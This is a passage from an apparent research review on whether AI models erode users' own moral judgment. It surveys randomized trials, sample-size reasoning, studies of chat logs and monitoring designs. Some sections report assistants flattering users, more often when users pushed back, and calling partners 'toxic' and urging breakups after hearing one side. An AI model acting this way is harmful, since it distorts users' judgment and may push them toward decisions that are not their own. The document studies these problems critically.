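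The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found that AI tools adapted by teachers to their own courses raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. That resembles an assistant that asks for the user's view first, but the trial can't show which features of the tools helped.

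There is also evidence against making people wait for AI help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than students who had to read by themselves first. In a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that a tutor that avoids giving answers had only a small benefit a week later. Among pupils who had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of problem they had practised. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no gain on the matching problem they hadn't practised.

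These experiments show that good results with an assistant can accompany better, worse or unchanged results without it, so a developer has to test how users do without the assistant. The experiments don't settle whether moral verdicts make people dependent. GPT Tutor also had a correct solution to guide its hints, while an assistant that questions someone about a promise has none, so its hints could lead them away from a good answer.

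### How many people, and for how long

A common rule for comparing the averages of two equal-sized groups is that each needs about 16/d² people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the 80%.

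If the standard deviation in the invented trial is 20 points, the 11-point gap between the verdict group and people who practised alone is 0.55 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 53 people per group. The four-point gap between the verdict group and people who did an unrelated task is 0.2 standard deviations, which takes 400 per group. Showing that an assistant is worse than practice therefore takes far fewer participants than showing that it leaves people worse off than if they had never used it. If only 80% of participants come back after six weeks, the researcher has to recruit 500 per group, or 2,000 in all.

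The rule is a starting point for choosing a sample size. To detect a difference of 0.25, it gives 256 people per group, but Landes and colleagues planned for 207. They probably needed fewer because they measured everyone before and after the advice. A study needs more people if it assigns whole classes or families to an assistant. Trattner argues that no default sample size is defensible, because the number needed also depends on how many different cases people judge. Even a thousand people judging one promise would reveal very little about moral judgment in general.

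A trial can find no significant difference even when an assistant does harm, so Trattner recommends deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter. If that threshold is five points and the 90% confidence interval runs from −3 to 2, the researcher can say the groups did about equally well. If the interval runs from −9 to 4, the assistant may have done real damage that the trial was too small to detect.

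Participants must also take the test without AI, which is hard to ensure online. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to break the rules on the first test, even with supervisors in the room. They estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the immediate gain. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a trial on a programming course, students took the delayed test on paper during a supervised final exam, about six weeks after the lesson. A spoken interview could also work well for moral explanations, because the interviewer can ask what would change the participant's mind.

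Six weeks may still be too short if dependence builds up slowly. An adult who has spent 30 years learning about promises is unlikely to lose that understanding in one afternoon with an assistant, but might lose it after two years of asking for verdicts. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed mathematics students on a commercial learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared and found that they spent less time on problems and learned less from them. But the study didn't assign students to use AI, so its conclusion depends on comparing problems AI could easily answer with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

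A company that runs an assistant could do better by randomly assigning consenting users to get a verdict first or be asked for their own view first, then inviting both groups to a supervised test six months later. Emergencies would have to be exempt. The company would also need to follow up with people who stopped using the assistant, because those who find the questions annoying may be the ones who most wanted to be told the answer. If it tested only the users who stayed, asking questions first could appear to work just because those people had left.

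## Finding dependence in real conversations

A six-month trial is slow and expensive, but a company that runs an assistant already has records of what its users ask. Researchers have searched such records and found many signs that people are letting AI make judgments for them. They can't tell from the records whether this has made anyone's own judgment worse.

### How often people ask for a judgment

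Cheng and colleagues set out to measure how often people use an assistant as an "oracle", meaning an authority on subjective personal questions. They identified four things people want help with. For each, they contrasted a request that hands the judgment over with one that keeps it. The laptop user might make any of these eight requests:

| What she wants | Handing the judgment over | Keeping it |
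|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Is my uncle annoyed with me?" | Contextualizer: "Why might my uncle have gone quiet?" |
| To judge an act | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to sell online?" | Deliberator: "What should I think about in judging that?" |
| To choose | Decision-maker: "Which buyer should I sell to?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write a text calling off the deal." | Editor: "Here's my text to him. Make it kinder." |

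The second row is the most relevant to moral questions, but they appear in the other rows too. For example, "Which buyer should I sell to?" counts as a request for a decision, although it is also a moral question. The evaluator role also covers predictions and questions of etiquette. So none of the study's figures is a count of requests for moral verdicts.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the messages into these eight roles or marked them as not applicable. Two people independently labelled 219 messages to check its labels. The model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.65 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing large groups, but up to three in ten labels may be open to dispute.

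The researchers first applied this method to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. The WildChat prompts come from conversations with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and the smaller ThoughtTrace collection dates from 2026. In both, more than 90% of requests about beliefs (the first two rows of the table) asked the AI for the interpretation or judgment itself. Requests about actions split roughly evenly.

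The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the labels describe what users typed, which may differ from what they wanted. People normally raise the subject by asking "Was I unfair?", even with a friend they want to talk it over with. Hardly anyone asks a friend how different people might see their behaviour.

The researchers also studied chat histories donated by 52 people, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, the share that asked the AI to make the judgment rose steadily. Among all messages, it rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but that trend wasn't statistically significant. The first three months contain only 82 messages from three people, so the 7.3% is about six messages. WildChat's trend towards asking for evaluations was also no longer significant when the researchers counted every prompt.

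The last two years of donated data are better evidence. Over that period, the odds that a message asked for an evaluation rose by about 31% a year in conversations about relationships and 49% a year in those about work and learning. But the rise was among only 52 people, so a few prolific users could account for much of it.

### What users think they do, and what they want

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Asking for help weighing a judgment came second in their combined ranking but second to last in their messages. Asking for decisions came fourth in the ranking and first in the messages. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common use.

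Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording, which described the deliberator role as helping "me get more information to make a judgment". Someone who asks whether her manager was unfair, reads the answer and then makes up her own mind could honestly say that this is what she does. But 35 of the donors expressed surprise at their results, so many had probably also misjudged their habits.

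Only six of the 52 leaned towards being told what to do, so their preferences don't match their messages either. Overall, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. The most common resolution, made by 19, was to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions, while seven wanted to use AI more.

People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate test, 198 people compared direct replies with replies from models that the researchers had retrained to leave more of the judgment to the user. People picked the retrained model's reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked to imagine that they wanted to develop their own interpretation. Both figures are close to even, but a company that trains its assistant on answers to the first question would repeatedly push it slightly towards direct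 replies.

### What leads people to ask

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 American adults, who each discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apologise after a disagreement in which they thought they were right. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others talked to an AI playing a person and thought it was another participant. Those who knew handed over the judgment in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others.

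The two groups hardly differed in their first messages, which participants wrote before getting any reply (29.7% and 26.4%). This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that people ask more of an AI because they see it as both warm and competent. If beliefs about AI were the main cause, the gap should have been there from the start. The AI playing a person also wrote differently, and its replies may have prompted fewer requests.

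A three-week study gives firmer evidence that an assistant's behaviour matters. Researchers randomly assigned 1,015 people to an AI that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. People handed over the judgment in 5.4% of their messages to the affirming AI and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Users of the challenging AI also asked for more evaluations over time. So making an assistant contradict people to stop it flattering them may lead to more requests for verdicts. The effect is small, at about one message in a hundred, and the researchers had made the affirming and challenging AIs more one-sided than a normal assistant.

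### When the assistant becomes the judge

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could weaken people's own judgment. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

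The scale for value judgments has four levels. At "none", the AI helps the user clarify her values and offers several perspectives. At "mild", she occasionally asks for its opinion. At "moderate", she regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". At "severe", she systematically hands over her moral judgment to the AI, and might write, "I only trust your ethical guidance".

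The sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as those about coding, and a more capable one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe.

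According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgments. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential. A chart in the summary puts moderate cases at about one in 210 and mild ones at one in 70. Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software.

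A typical severe pattern involved romantic relationships. Over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had handled a quarrel correctly. The AI called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Users seldom objected, although the AI had heard only one side. They tended to keep asking for the same kind of verdict, whereas conversations that distorted someone's view of reality usually got worse as they went on.

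The scale is itself biased, because it gives its best rating to an assistant that never imposes a judgment. A woman who describes her partner hitting her may badly need to hear that this is abuse, yet the study lists calling a partner "abusive" as an example of the AI acting as a moral arbiter. A developer that tried to reduce the rate to zero would also remove verdicts that protect people, including those Peter needs about sexism.

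Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually judged or acted against her own values, which is unsurprising because those signs often included expressions of regret. The higher approval matters more to a developer, because it means that ratings given in the moment won't reveal the risk.

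### Why neither study shows lost ability

Asking for a verdict doesn't show that a user has become a worse judge or stopped trying to judge alone, because the record doesn't include any thinking she did before asking. She may have thought about the question for a week and want a second opinion, or she may have tried and failed, as Sreenivasan did with his cousin's hotel.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, and they don't claim to measure ability. They say that deferring isn't always harmful and that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. In the main sample, they found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably moved away from her own values. They rightly add that they could easily miss such cases, since people may not notice the change or come back to report it.

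Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't show whether AI use made people more dependent, because the two groups may have differed from the beginning. In ThoughtTrace, people who used AI at least weekly handed over the judgment more often than people who didn't use it regularly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. The most active users wrote more complex messages and set more complex tasks even in their early conversations, and individuals changed little over time. The user population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers had different habits.

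The same thing could produce a misleading trend in moral questions. Suppose 100 users ask for a verdict in 10% of their moral questions, and then 100 newcomers arrive who do so in 30% of theirs. If everyone asks the same number of moral questions, the overall rate doubles to 20% although nobody has changed. Hicke and Tomlinson didn't study moral questions, and six months may be too short to catch a slow decline. But their results give good reason to distrust any trend that doesn't follow the same people over time. They also found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, so WildChat is a poor guide to what ordinary people do.

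Even perfect records of the same people wouldn't show what they would have done without an AI assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, with ethics as one of nine categories. It acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

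### What a developer should monitor

Developers can still use records to decide where to look for dependence. The most useful comparison is between a user's recent conversations and her early ones. The signals below draw on patterns from both studies, but nobody has tested the suggested responses.

| Signal | Harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for verdicts on similar cases and no longer gives her own view | She is in a hurry, or has already thought about it | Ask for her view, then answer |
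| She keeps asking about a decision after getting a clear answer | She has learned something new | Ask what has changed; if nothing has, tell her that another answer is unlikely to settle her doubts |
| She writes "you know better than me" or asks permission for routine choices | She is joking or role-playing | Tell her what the assistant can't know, and suggest someone who knows her |
| She regrets acting on a verdict | The advice was sound but things went badly | Help her with the consequences; with her permission, review the advice |
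| The assistant condemns someone after hearing one side | The facts are clear, as with violence | Correct the assistant's training |

The response to a warning must do little harm when the warning is wrong, because it often will be. Suppose that one conversation in 2,100 is a severe case, and that a detector catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 210,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 severe cases and flag 2,099 others, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. Asking the flagged users for their own view would take each of them a few seconds. Refusing them verdicts would leave many without help they needed, including some who are about to wrong somebody.

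If many users each give their own views less and less often over several months, the developer should invite a sample of them to take a test without the assistant, alongside a comparison group. If they do worse than the comparison group, the developer has grounds to change how the assistant answers everyone. If they do just as well, the change may only mean that they have learned to ask questions more quickly.

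Anthropic reports that monitoring led it to change Claude's training. It found more cases of Claude flattering people in conversations about relationships than on any other topic, and Claude did so more often when people pushed back. It then trained Claude on artificial conversations with similar pressure. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as the previous version, though other changes to the model may have contributed. The company says it has also begun to monitor whether Claude preserves users' autonomy.

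A developer can also change how an assistant interprets a request. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to figure the matter out herself, the models gave fewer direct judgments. When the commercial models had to guess the user's goal, about half the time they assumed she wanted a fast answer. But a scoring model like those developers use in training gave lower scores to the models that had become least direct. If a developer makes this change without also changing the scoring, later training may undo it.

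### The privacy cost

A company can notice that someone has asked a fifth similar question only if it has stored the first four and linked them to her. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they may miss patterns that develop over time. Detecting those patterns would mean keeping a history of people's affairs, lies and family quarrels, including details about people like the uncle, who never agreed to be in it.

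Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. Researchers see only the summaries, which protects users' privacy. But the researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell how many times a user had asked before.

Cheng and colleagues could follow individuals because the donors downloaded their own histories and uploaded them to a tool that labelled each message. The donors then sent the researchers the labels without the conversations. This is probably the most practical method for outside researchers, who have no access to a company's records, but it gives them an unusual sample. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and only 52 finished.

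A developer could borrow the idea by storing a few labels for each consenting user, such as whether she gave her own view, and deleting the conversation text. She should be able to see and erase the labels. Even a count of how often someone has asked whether she did wrong is sensitive, so the company should use it only to improve its replies to her.

### Whether people will come to judge alike

Monitoring individuals would not show whether people who consult the same few systems are coming to judge alike, which is the harm Fileva's argument points to. The 2025 review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* treats it as still an open question whether models preserve the variety of human perspectives or "default to a narrow, socially normative median".

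The most direct evidence is mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Compared with that group, people who had talked to any of the three chatbots gave more weight to personal interests, especially their own success, and less to their relations with others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and had almost disappeared by the next task.

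All three assistants moved people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice became more alike. These findings are compatible because if a hundred laptop sellers each move ten points towards selling online, they disagree with one another as much as before, but more of them sell online instead of to their uncles. A study of 200 people who each had one short conversation also can't rule out that views converge over years.

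Differences between models offer some protection, but only if people use different models or one person asks several. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. But models can disagree with each other without any of them reflecting the range of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) examined 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum and found that models' judgments matched people's less well the more people disagreed. A user with a hard question is therefore likely to get a poor idea of what other people think about it.

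Outside researchers can monitor some of this without user data. They can put the same disputed dilemmas to each new model in several wordings and publish how often it takes each side. If a model nearly always takes one side where people are evenly split, its developer should have it explain the disagreement instead. Finding out whether users' views are converging is harder, because researchers need to know what users thought before they read the assistant's answer. An assistant that asks users for their views first would collect that information, with their consent, but researchers would still have to compare these users with people who don't use an assistant.
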